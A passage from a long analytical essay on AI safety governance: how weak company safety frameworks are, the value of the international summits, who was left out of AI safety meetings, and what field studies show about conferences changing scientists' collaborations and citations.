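The frameworks that did appear are mostly weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were likely because aviation has had decades to develop its rules, but companies could do much better by adopting each other's practices. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

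Vague wording was a large part of the problem. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and several measured their risks against those of competitors, which could allow standards to fall at all of them. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why. The scores are based on what companies wrote, and their behavior may be better or worse.

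Lawmakers have since turned parts of the promise into law. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. A draft of the code included this requirement in January 2025, before the Seoul deadline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. Developers that break their own rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which gives them a reason to write rules that are easy to follow. The European approach is better in this respect because the company doesn't choose the criteria.

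Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee good conduct. xAI has one, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave the company a failing grade in July 2026. Mistral came last, despite being based in the European Union, which has strict rules.

### Trade fairs or institutions?

Some people think the summits have turned into trade fairs, and New Delhi is their best example. The headline of Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also mentions a "$200 billion boost." No summit since Bletchley has had "safety" in its name. In New Delhi, safety researchers discussed international coordination in a one-hour session on the fifth day, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

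Others credit the summits with a science report that governments help to commission, public bodies that test models, and company safety frameworks that regulators can now demand. Each view is right about different years, because all three date from Bletchley and Seoul, and neither Paris nor New Delhi has added anything comparable.

Only governments could have done most of this. California, for example, can fine an AI company, while scientists can only ask it to test its model. But the texts governments agree on are weak, because dozens of delegations have to accept every line, and a new administration can lose interest. The scientists needed only one another's agreement, so they could list things that AI must never do. Their statements also had both Chinese and Western signatories in 2024 and 2025, when China did not join the Seoul declaration and the United States did not join the Paris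 one.

The science report combines the strengths of the summits and the scientists' dialogues, because governments gave it official standing and then let experts write it. Nobody has managed to do the same for the enforcement plan from Beijing. An international audit of national AI rules would need the consent of the United States and China. At the UN dialogue in July 2026, the United States took part only at working level and gave a speech about adoption and economic growth.

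## Who was left out of these meetings, and what difference did it make?

At most of the meetings described so far, from MIRI's workshops to the government summits, the organisers chose the guests. Trade unions, human rights groups, scholars of science policy and researchers in AI ethics (who study harms such as biased decisions and surveillance) have objected to those choices. Their complaints differ, and some are better supported by evidence than others.

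### FLI, longtermism and the companies

Blue and Hogan argue that FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar steered the whole debate about AI principles. FLI promotes longtermism, which focuses on the far future, and it published one of the earliest lists of principles. Once that list had included superintelligence alongside privacy, people who wrote later lists had to take a position on superintelligence too. Legislators who spend time on machines that may one day escape control have less time for systems that already set wages and screen tenants. Company leaders also helped draft the list, and its principles were only voluntary, so a company could sign it, look responsible and tell governments that no law was needed. Blue and Hogan cite a 2008 warning from Paul Berg, who led the biologists' meeting at Asilomar in 1975. He wrote that scientists from public institutions should work out rules with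 the wider public early, and that once corporate scientists dominate a subject "it will simply be too late".

Some of their facts are wrong. They put attendance at over 1,000, about six times the real number. They list Meredith Whittaker among the critics who were conspicuously absent, but Conn names her in the group photograph. They also list the Distributed AI Research Institute, which did not exist until 2021. Only two of the conference's five half-day sessions were about human-level AI or superintelligence. The others dealt mostly with jobs, economics, law and ethics.

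The charge about industry is better supported. Of the 51 speakers Conn names for the main conference, 18 worked at technology companies (counting OpenAI, then a nonprofit). Microsoft, Google and IBM each had someone on the seven-member organising committee. The privacy principle also has a gap that suits companies, because it gives people rights over the data they generate but, as Blue and Hogan point out, not over data that others collect about them. It doesn't help someone who is refused a loan because of a data broker's guesses. A wider range of guests might have caught this, though the head of the American Civil Liberties Union was there and the gap remained. FLI's later conduct is hard to reconcile with serving industry, since it has asked companies to pause their largest training runs and to hold off developing superintelligence until the public supports it.

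### Who chooses the question

Ben Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who study science and democracy, criticise the 1975 Asilomar model. Their objection would apply even if every biologist there had been honest and every rule had worked. As Blue and Hogan report it, Hurlbut thinks people should work out together what the public good is and shape technology to serve it, but the 1975 model leaves this to the inventors. The biologists decided that the question was how to keep altered microbes inside the laboratory. Everyone else could accept the answer or protest, but nobody asked them whether they wanted genetic engineering, or what for. People who meet to discuss how to make superintelligence safe can likewise take it for granted that somebody will build it.

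Many of the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference met again in 2000, at a workshop organised by the lawyer and medical ethicist Alexander Capron, and called their earlier model out of date. One reason was the growth of the industry. They also thought opinions about biotechnology had become so polarised that a consensus might be impossible, and that the fight over genetically modified food in the 1990s had shown that assurances about containment don't satisfy people whose objections are commercial or ethical.

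Organisers of later meetings added ethicists and lawyers. Berg helped run one in 2015 on editing DNA that people pass on to their children, and three years later He Jiankui edited human embryos anyway. Critics say that inviting a few more kinds of expert still leaves the public listening rather than taking part. Jasanoff and Hurlbut instead proposed a global observatory for gene editing that would bring in a much wider range of views.

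This criticism is about who gets to decide, so better rules can't answer it. But it is also hard to act on. A biologist in 1975 needed to know which experiments were safe to restart, and a worldwide discussion about the purposes of genetics would not have provided an answer for years. FLI's 2025 statement, which would prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support, is closer to Hurlbut's view than anything in the 2017 principles.

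### A close community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. It starts with an imaginary computer science student who joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. The student never has to spend time with anyone who thinks the field's premise is mistaken. The paper covers forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, so it doesn't test what conferences do, though a weekend at EA Global would fit easily into the student's story.

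Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives some idea of the cost. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. David Krueger, a professor at Montreal, found that safety researchers outside universities had a simple reason for not publishing in such venues: everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Much of the field's money also comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. (It is the main funder of Transformer too.)

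People who mostly work with friends may not ask outsiders to check their results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked in ten alignment papers for an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of the main claim, and found none. This was a pilot in which one person classified the papers, and with so few papers, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie gives no comparable figure for other AI research, where independent checks may be just as rare.

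Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, in a paper presented in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, trace the ambition to build AGI through transhumanism to the eugenics movement. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping beliefs, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom spoke at both the first Singularity Summit in 2006 and Asilomar in 2017. Organisers who came up through one small movement will tend to think of its members when they need an expert on the future of AI.

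That is a good reason to check their guest lists, but the history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to fear advanced AI after spending their careers on neural networks, and their arguments would be no better or worse if transhumanism had never existed. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan also questions whether such a broad label is informative.

### The letter over Bletchley

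On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International and trade union federations that represent tens of millions of workers. The main text of the letter appears in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that was too concerned with speculation about existential risks, and said the companies building the systems were seeking to shape the rules. They wrote that AI was already harming many people, for example when an algorithm fires them or unfairly marks them as a bad risk for a loan. They wanted the people most exposed to such harms to take part on equal terms.

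This is partly a claim about fairness, but the people left out also know things that the others don't. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives the example of a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons connected with race or sex. The software may be working as expected and hasn't been hacked, so a test for malfunctions would find nothing wrong. The applicant needs an explanation in order to complain. But the American executive order on AI, issued the same week as the summit, required developers to share safety results with the government, which doesn't help the applicant. A union that handled such cases would have known to ask for explanations.

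The guest list was less one-sided than the letter suggests. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 from industry. The list included Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, which both supported the letter, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. On the second day, Amba Kak of AI Now warned ministers and chief executives about "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors", according to AI Now's *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023).

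But the unions' complaint was justified. The organisers invited Palantir and Helsing, a German defence start-up, but no trade unions. Kak was invited to speak but had little influence over the result, because diplomats had settled most of the declaration in advance. The prime minister's representatives began talking to other countries and leading AI companies in early September, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), whereas civil society groups got a round table with a minister.

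### Why organisers keep the list short

The Future of Life Institute kept reporters out of its Puerto Rico meeting "to facilitate candid and constructive discussions", according to its *AI conference* (2015). Company staff have particular reason to want reporters kept out. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that lawyers, policy staff and press officers there combed through research papers for unflattering implications. A researcher under that kind of review might still tell someone from a rival company that a safety test had failed, and learn that the rival's had failed in the same way, but only if neither of them expected it to be reported. Academics also had reason to worry about press coverage. In January 2015, a young professor could reasonably fear appearing in a newspaper story about killer robots shortly before a tenure decision.

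Small groups also find it easier to write something. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, who helped to plan Bletchley, defended a list of about 100 people by citing the size of the venue and the need for a tightly focused summit. Technical questions need technical guests, too, because someone who has never trained a model will struggle to judge whether a proposed test would detect a dangerous one. And a retreat can bring together a wider range of people than the conferences researchers usually attend. One participant told the Future of Life Institute that Asilomar was unlike other AI conferences because it mixed technologists with economists and ethicists.

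These are good arguments for privacy, small numbers and some technical guests, but they don't explain who gets the remaining places. A union official can keep a confidence as well as a chief executive can, and giving unions two of Bletchley's 40 industry places would not have made the summit bigger. Non-technical guests can have relevant expertise too. A lawyer who has fought many unfair dismissal cases knows things about firing people by algorithm that the engineer who wrote the algorithm probably doesn't.

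### Counting the guests

Published lists let us check some of this, though they record different details. For the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2017 conference, the programme is the best guide to influence, and it gives most speakers' employers. FLI's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) has biographies for the sequel in Puerto Rico, and the table uses the first 41 in alphabetical order. The last row covers a report's lead authors from a 2024 meeting on openness in AI, which had a very different guest list.

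| Meeting | Who is counted | From companies | From American institutions | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, Asilomar, 2017 | 51 speakers | 18 (35%) | About 36 (71%) | 8 (16%) |
| FLI, Puerto Rico, 2019 | 41 participants | 8 (20%) | About 24 (59%) | 12 (29%) |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 120 governments and organisations | 40 (33%) | 20 of the 40 from industry | No names published |
| Columbia Convening, 2024 | 20 authors | 4 (20%) | About 17 (85%) | At least 10 (50%) |

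The figures for women are approximate because they rely on names. Women made up about 19% of the 156 people on the 2017 list, a slightly higher share than among the speakers. The count of American companies at Bletchley comes from UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

FLI's guests became more varied between 2017 and 2019. Two of the 41 worked for the Chinese company Tencent, but none worked for an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. At least 14 worked for or with FLI, FHI, MIRI or a similar group, which supports Ahmed's description of a close community. Only two of the biographies mention the use of AI in policing or the courts. Bletchley included a wider range of countries, but of the 28 governments, only Brazil's was from Latin America and only Kenya's, Nigeria's and Rwanda's were from Africa.

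### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

If safety and ethics researchers attend different meetings, they may also write few papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure this. They collected 102,329 papers published since 2020 by twelve conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, and searched them for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms. A language model then removed papers that weren't about either subject. Of the remaining 6,442, 2,874 had only safety terms, 2,959 had only ethics terms, and 609 had both.

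Roytburg and Miller then linked researchers who had written a paper together, keeping the 4,564 with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, compared with 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The combined figure would be higher than both if each cross-field collaboration counts once in the total and once for each field. For every cross-field collaboration, there would then be 2.77 within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 collaborations, or 83.1%, would stay within one field.

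That sum excludes authors who had used terms from both fields, and they make up 51% of the network. The headline figure therefore seems to describe only the other half, who had used terms from just one field. The separation among them is still strong, because random pairing would keep only about half of their collaborations within one field.

The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, compared with 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. They take the 58.0% figure as a sign that contact depends on a few people, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds because most research networks have a few very busy members. A better sign of distance is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

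None of this shows that guest lists caused the division. The data don't record who attended which meeting, they leave out most workshops, and they begin three years after Asilomar. If two people met at a retreat and changed each other's minds, the data wouldn't show it unless they wrote a paper. Safety and ethics researchers also tend to have different training and work in different departments, which would keep them apart even if every meeting were open. Organisers may have invited people from a field that had already split. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks, and note that even IASEAI, which set out to unite the two subjects, tends to separate them in its call for papers.

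### What a different guest list produced

In October 2023 Mozilla and Columbia University responded to the Bletchley summit with an open letter that called openness in AI "an antidote not a poison". More than 1,800 people signed it. The two organisations then started the Columbia Convenings, a series of meetings about AI systems that outsiders can inspect, download and modify. Participants in the first meeting wrote a framework for what "open" should mean. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on the second, which brought more than 45 people to San Francisco on 19 November 2024.

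Twelve participants spent six weeks before the meeting writing a 40-page background paper. People from AI Now, the Partnership on AI, several universities, Meta, Mistral and Google DeepMind wrote the final report. The group worked on problems that developers already had, such as speech-to-text software for doctors that had put racial remarks and imaginary treatments into patients' records. They mapped the tools that can prevent such failures and the gaps between those tools, and found too few safety tests in languages other than English. Their five research priorities include safeguards for AI agents and better content filters, and they wanted affected communities to have a say in what counts as harm.

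The sharpest contrast with other meetings concerns models that anyone can download. The 2026 Singapore Consensus named such models as one of three urgent subjects for safety research. François and colleagues concluded that openness can make AI safer, because independent researchers can look for faults and fix them. Both groups included experts and company staff, so the choice of experts probably explains some of the difference.

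The guest list can't explain all of the outcome, because the organisers also chose the question. Mozilla makes open-source software, Meta and Mistral had released models for anyone to download, and the founding letter had already supported openness. Blue and Hogan make much the same criticism of FLI. The Columbia authors were also more American than FLI's speakers, and communities that AI had harmed were again mostly discussed rather than represented. François and colleagues say their work informed parts of the French government's summit in February 2025, but don't identify a decision it changed.

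### Designs that answer part of the criticism

Organisers can publish the guest list, as FLI did for its conferences in 2015, 2017 and 2019, and as the British government did for Bletchley and Seoul. Outsiders can then count who was there and catch mistakes such as Blue and Hogan's. The list is more useful if it comes out early. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023), the Bletchley list appeared on 31 October, the day before the summit and the day after the civil society letter. A month's notice would have let the unions ask for a particular seat while one could still be given.

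Minority statements would show how much agreement there was. Courts have long published dissenting opinions, but AI safety meetings seem to have barely tried this. The closest example is FLI's collection of comments on the Asilomar principles, in which some signatories explained their doubts. FLI could also have released the draft principles that fell short of 90% agreement, along with their scores. This would have taken very little effort and identified no one.

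Organisers could also be more selective about what they keep secret. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for alignment papers, so that researchers can withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details without hiding everything else. Organisers could similarly publish a meeting's agenda and main arguments but withhold the speakers' names and anything that would help an attacker.

During the week of the closed summit at Bletchley, the AI Fringe (2023) held open discussions in London and elsewhere for groups that debates about AI usually leave out. These events let more people express their views, but the summit's delegates had no obligation to consider them.

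Open comment can have more effect if it comes before the drafting. FLI invited discussion of its principles only after its guests had adopted them. The UN probably came closest to meeting Hurlbut's objection when it collected written submissions before its July 2026 dialogue. These let people say what they thought the meeting should be about, although governments still did the negotiating.

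## What does research on science show that conferences can change?

Arguments over guest lists matter only if attending a meeting changes what people do afterwards. AI safety meetings are poor evidence on this, because organisers mostly choose guests who are already interested. Researchers who study other sciences have gathered better evidence, some by assigning scientists to sessions at random and others by studying accidents such as a cancelled conference. The question also matters financially, since scientists spend tens of billions of dollars a year on conferences, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Are Conferences Worth the Time and Money?* (2022).

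### Ninety minutes at Harvard

The best experiment, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017), took place at Harvard Medical School in early 2012. The school was offering up to $800,000 for new medical uses of advanced imaging, such as PET scans. Applicants first had to attend one of three evening symposia, so the experimenters could control whom they met there. Each night the experimenters split the participants at random among four rooms of about 30 to 40 people. Everyone had a poster describing a research idea. For 45 minutes half the room stood beside their posters while the other half walked around and asked questions, and then they swapped.

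Among the 402 participants, about 26,600 pairs attended on the same night. Pairs in the same room were 75% more likely to later apply for a grant together than pairs in different rooms (0.28% compared with 0.16%). Both rates are low because anyone at a large meeting will work with only a few of the people there.

Random assignment removes the selection problem, but the result depends on about eight extra pairs. Nineteen same-room pairs applied together, compared with the 11 or so expected at the other pairs' rate. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, and their basic estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The sessions probably helped, but the true effect could be much smaller than 75%.

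The pairs in different rooms also had a fair chance of finding each other. They heard the same introduction and could mingle over refreshments in the break. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details. Since everyone had the same written information, any benefit from the sessions came from people talking to each other.

The benefit went almost entirely to pairs from the same clinical area, such as two neurologists. The published figures imply that about 1.3% of these pairs applied together if they had shared a room, compared with 0.4% otherwise. For pairs from different areas, the rate was about 0.14% either way. The sessions also gave no extra benefit to pairs of an imaging specialist and a clinician, although progress in the field depends on combining their knowledge. These results offer little encouragement to organisers who hope to bring distant specialties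 together.

A grant application only starts a project, and a chance meeting can take years to lead to a paper. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of William Earnshaw, a cell biologist who happened to hear a talk on models of chromosomes in 2013. He told the speakers that his laboratory's methods could improve their models, and they published together in *Science* five years later.

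Lane and colleagues therefore followed the Harvard participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. At the symposia, participants had worn electronic badges that recorded when two people stood face to face. The badges worked for 306 of them, giving 15,817 pairs. On average, sharing a room made no detectable difference to how many papers a pair later wrote together. The contacts people make in the first few weeks after a meeting may therefore be a poor measure of its success.

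The effect depended on how much two people's clinical areas overlapped. Talking led to about 1.2 more joint papers when the areas partly overlapped, but about one fewer when they were the same, the reverse of the short-term result. Lane and colleagues think people need some common ground to understand each other, but may become competitors with too much.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Only about 300 pairs had partly overlapping areas, and the confidence interval for their extra papers runs from −0.2 to 2.6. The statistical model also predicts that same-area pairs who talked would cite each other −2.2 times, which is impossible. So the sizes of these effects are unreliable, and someone should repeat the experiment before organisers seat people by how much their interests overlap.

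### A hurricane and a series of small meetings

A much larger test came in 2012, when Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting. Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, assembled data on 17,467 academics and compared how their collaborations changed with and without a conference. They estimate that the cancellation made people 16% less likely to write an article with another participant.

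This is strong evidence because the storm had nothing to do with how sociable or ambitious the political scientists were. The effect is smaller than Harvard's 75%, but Campos and colleagues counted published articles by people who would mostly have chosen for themselves whom to meet, while the Harvard researchers counted grant applications by people who had spent an evening in the same room.

Campos and colleagues also found that collaborations between people who attended conferences that did take place produced more successful papers, especially when the team was new or its members worked in different places. This finding is weaker evidence of causation, since better researchers may find it easier to attract partners at a conference.

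Other evidence comes from the Scialog meetings, run for scientists from different disciplines by an American funder, the Research Corporation for Science Advancement (RCSA). Fewer than 70 people attend each meeting, mostly young faculty from the United States and Canada. They spend three days in discussion groups chosen by an algorithm, then form their own teams of two to four and propose projects. RCSA funds 17% to 33% of the proposals.

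Because the organisers set the groups, researchers know who has met whom. The 2022 study that Northwestern Engineering describes found that scientists who interacted in assigned sessions were more likely to form productive collaborations. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation because the organisers decided who met. Zajdela and Landry (2026) explain in *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* that earlier research on pairs estimated the effect of meeting by using alternative schedules that the organisers might have drawn up.

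Zajdela and Landry's own study is about groups of three. Across the first meetings of four Scialog series, 52 of about 114,000 possible trios formed a team. To measure contact, they divided the length of each session by the number of people in it, so ten minutes of contact could mean half an hour in a group of three or an hour and a half in a group of nine.

Ten such minutes with all three people present were associated with 22 times higher odds of forming a team. The odds were about 13 times higher when each of the three pairs had met separately, and 2.4 times higher when only one pair had met. The model puts the odds for three people with no contact at about 1 in 20,000, so a 22-fold increase still makes them only about 1 in 900.

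Zajdela and Landry say their results are not causal evidence, so the results don't show that organisers should put possible teams in a small group together instead of introducing people two at a time. The earlier researchers compared the pairs with alternative schedules, but Zajdela and Landry did not do this for the trios. Zajdela worked on all of these Scialog studies, which concern one funder's unusually structured meetings, so it would help if another group repeated the research elsewhere.

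### In person or online

The 2022 Scialog study found that assigned sessions helped whether the conference was in person or online. A later study was more favourable to meeting in person. According to RCSA (2025), it compares team formation, community building and engagement in the two formats, using six years of Scialog data from before, during and after the pandemic. Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World* (2025) describes the research as showing how in-person events foster community building and collaboration.

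These findings are compatible. An organiser can put four people in a video call as easily as around a table, and they can discover a shared interest in either. But a dinner where one of them meets the other sixty guests is harder to reproduce online. The pandemic also changed much else about scientists' lives, so comparing meetings before, during and after it can't isolate the effect of the format as well as random assignment would.

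For AI safety, this suggests that organisers who only want to introduce people could try assigned video sessions first, which would save most of the money and could include people who can't get a visa. Flying everyone to one place is easier to justify when the aim is to build a lasting community. EA Global's staff also believe that people are less likely to change careers after an online event, but none of the Scialog studies tested that.

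### Eighty guests at the Harvard rates

Suppose an organiser invites 80 people, about as many as FLI had in Puerto Rico. They make

80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 pairs.

About five pairs would apply for a grant together at the 0.16% rate for Harvard pairs in different rooms, compared with about nine at the 0.28% rate for pairs in the same room. The sessions would therefore add about four joint applications, with a confidence interval from almost none to six.

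To get all four, the organiser has to make sure every pair shares a session. With two rooms of 40 people, only 1,560 pairs would share a room, and the expected total would fall from 9 applications to about 7. The organiser would have to reshuffle the rooms and run more sessions to bring the other pairs together.

Whether four extra applications are worth the cost depends on how good they are. Open Philanthropy gave roughly $1,100 per person for the New Orleans Alignment Workshop. At that rate, 80 places would cost $88,000, or $22,000 for each extra application. Harvard's reviewers scored applications from same-room pairs about the same as those from other pairs. Boudreau and colleagues don't claim that the sessions made science more productive, since the participants could have spent the evening on research.

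These numbers are only a loose guide to the effect of an AI safety meeting, partly because the 5 applications don't show what would have happened without a meeting. The Harvard pairs in different rooms still attended the same event and received the booklet, so the experiment measures the effect of the session, not of the whole symposium.

The Harvard researchers also had an unusually good reason to find a partner, because every grant application needed at least two people and was due in about a month. FLI's 2015 conference was slightly similar in that a grants competition followed it, but most AI safety meetings don't end with anything to apply for. Without a grant, both rates would probably be lower.

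Distance and familiarity also matter. The Harvard participants worked in the same city and for related institutions, but two people who meet at an Alignment Workshop may live on different continents or work for rival companies that won't let them share results. In a small field, many guests already know each other, so introducing them does nothing, though an introduction could help a newcomer a lot.

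Longer meetings, where the same few people spend days at a whiteboard, are clearly different from 90 minutes among posters. Twelve people at a MIRI workshop made 66 pairs, so if 0.28% of pairs collaborated, one would expect a single collaboration from about five workshops. Yet the April 2013 workshop alone led to a paper with six authors, though this was MIRI's best case and some of those people had worked on the problem before.

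### Which ideas spread

People at a conference may learn about work they would otherwise have missed, even if they don't find a collaborator. In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, de Leon and McQuillin (2018) used a set of 29,142 articles to compare those affected by the cancellation caused by the hurricane with the others. They estimate that presenting an article at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

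Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas*, studied what happens in the audience. They used data from Confer, an app in which people at 25 computer science conferences marked the papers they liked and got a personal schedule. Sometimes a person had liked two papers whose authors were speaking at the same time, and could hear only one. The researchers used these clashes to estimate the effect of a talk:

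Y = τ / (n + 1) + P + U + ε

Y is 1 if the person later cites the paper and 0 if not, *n* is the number of clashing talks, and τ is the effect of having a full chance to hear the talk. With one clash, the person can attend only half of the talks they like in that slot, so each talk counts for half of τ. P accounts for some papers being more popular than others, U accounts for some people citing more than others, and ε is whatever remains. Without P, talks would look more effective than they are if a famous author got a good time slot.

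Within two years, people with no chance of hearing a talk cited 2.4% of the papers they had marked as liked. A full chance of hearing it added 1.5 percentage points. The talks also increased citations to other papers in the same session that the listener had not marked. For these, a full chance to attend added 0.5 points to a base rate of 0.4%. Combining both effects across all the data, Teplitskiy and colleagues attribute 30.5% of the extra citations to accidental discovery. All of these people could read the papers online, so the talks must have had an effect beyond providing access.

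The schedule was not random, and people may have rearranged it around the talks they cared about most. Most of the data come from two conferences on how people use computers. But the comparison is much better evidence than asking attendees what they learned.

Most of the benefit went to papers close to the listener's own work. For the closest quarter of papers, the chance to attend added 2.7 points if the listener had liked the paper and 1.9 if they had not. For the most distant quarter, it added about one point for liked papers and nothing for the others. Someone who works on image recognition may therefore discover another paper on image recognition, but is much less likely to take up an unfamiliar subject. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a talk on AI risk in an ordinary session will attract passers-by.

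A citation is also a small change, since someone can cite a paper on misaligned AI as background, or to disagree with it, without changing their own research.

### Four decades of meeting the same people

A single conference may be too short to have much effect. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) pays researchers to meet repeatedly and gives them only small grants for the research itself. Its programme on cosmology and gravity started in the mid-1980s and lasted more than 35 years.

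*Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (Buehler, Daley and Demes, 2024) compared the programme's 93 members with 93 researchers chosen from more than 26,000 who had written papers with members. It matched each member with someone who had started publishing at about the same time, had published about as much and had a similar number of co-authors.

| Publications, 1996–2021 | Programme members | Matched researchers |
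|---|---|---|
| Citations per publication | 95.8 | 64 |
| Citations relative to the world average of 1 for similar work | 3.63 | 2.78 |
| Publications in the most-cited 1% | 1,130 | 742 |
| Share with authors in more than one country | 71.5% | 75.4% |
| Policy documents citing the work | 99 | 88 |
| Patents citing the work | 191 | 1,074 |

Members also wrote far more papers with one another than the matched researchers did. This was almost inevitable, because CIFAR brought its members together, while the matched researchers had no particular reason to know each other. A few founding members were already collaborating before the programme began.

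The higher citation counts are more interesting, but they could come from CIFAR's choice of members. Most early members were already established researchers. Buehler and colleagues matched people by how much they had published, not by how often others had cited them, so the members may have been better researchers from the start. Some also moved to Canada from universities such as Princeton and Cambridge, a much bigger change than going to meetings. Two of the three authors used to work at CIFAR.

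Patents cited the matched researchers' work more than five times as often as the members' work, which suggests that the groups differed in other ways. Buehler and colleagues think the members may have filed their own patents in Canada, which the database doesn't cover, but the matched researchers could also have done more applied research.

CIFAR chooses new programmes through a global competition, so researchers might get a better comparison by checking whether the groups that narrowly lost went on to collaborate without CIFAR's money. The study's results could reflect a large effect of repeated meetings, but they could also reflect CIFAR's skill at choosing cosmologists.

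### Do conferences change what people study?

For AI safety, getting new people to work on the problem may matter more than collaboration or citations. A professor who comes home from a conference and sets five students to work on alignment adds more to the field than two alignment researchers do by writing one paper together instead of two separately.

There is little evidence on whether conferences change what scientists study. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned scientists to a conference mainly to test whether they changed subject. Changes of subject are harder to measure than co-authorship or citations, because someone has to decide what counts as a new subject.

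Biomedical papers carry standard keywords, so Lane and colleagues could count how many keywords one member of a pair had used before the Harvard symposium and the other started using afterwards. Among pairs who already shared between 3 and 11 keywords, the share of a person's later keywords that came from the other person was 7.7% if they had talked, compared with 4.1% if they hadn't. That is about six new keywords each, roughly as many as a single paper carries. Pairs with less or more in common showed no clear difference.

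Lane and colleagues also report that same-room pairs were more likely to publish in journals on advanced imaging, the symposium's subject (21% versus 6%). They say this may mean that the sessions changed the direction of people's research. But the percentages appear to be shares of journals, not of pairs. The same-room group had published in 48 different journals and the much larger other group in 169, so ten imaging journals in each would produce those figures. A larger group will naturally publish in more kinds of journal, which lowers the share that are imaging journals even if nobody's interests have changed.

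*How do travel costs shape collaboration* reports that after travel costs fell, chemists took on more novel projects and more projects that combined knowledge from different subfields. Meeting in person may well affect what people work on. But cheaper travel makes every kind of visit easier, so conferences may account for little of the change. More novel projects also don't imply that chemists moved into a new field.

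Within AI safety, the closest thing to evidence is still Vael Gates's follow-up survey, which had no comparison group and covered private interviews rather than conferences.

Organisers could find out more by filling the last places at an oversubscribed workshop by lottery, then checking two years later which entrants were publishing on safety. If attending doubled the share who took up the subject, from 10% to 20%, they would need about 200 lottery winners and 200 losers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Most of these meetings are too small for that, so several would have to run lotteries for a few years and combine their results.

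### Why a founding meeting may be different

Better evidence about ordinary conferences might still not settle what the Puerto Rico or Asilomar meetings changed. A political scientist who missed the 2012 meeting could go to the next one, and meanwhile had colleagues, journals and seminars in the same discipline. In January 2015, a professor curious about AI safety had very few other places to discuss it with established researchers, so missing the Puerto Rico meeting could have mattered much more than missing one of many political science conferences.

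However, people usually start a field when interest in it is already growing. If FLI had not held its conference, someone else might have organised one within a year or two, in which case FLI's had little lasting effect. Studies of annual meetings can't show how large that effect was.

These studies also estimate averages, and a founding meeting may matter because of one unusual event. The Harvard experiment helps estimate how often two scientists will apply together for a $50,000 grant, but it provides almost no evidence about the chance that a billionaire will announce a $10 million gift on the last day of a meeting. If one meeting in fifty leads to something like that, it could be worth more than all the joint papers from the other forty-nine, and a study of ten meetings would probably miss it.

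Looking only at famous meetings creates the opposite problem, because a fair estimate of what meetings achieve has to include those that changed little. People remember the Puerto Rico conference because the field grew afterwards. The AAAI's 2009 panel also brought leading researchers together at a retreat, but most of them left sceptical about the largest risks.

The usual comparison between people who attended and people who didn't can also miss a conference's effect entirely. Suppose a conference makes AI safety respectable, and the share of professors willing to work on it rises from 2% to 10% in both groups. The comparison would then show no effect, because it only measures differences between the groups.
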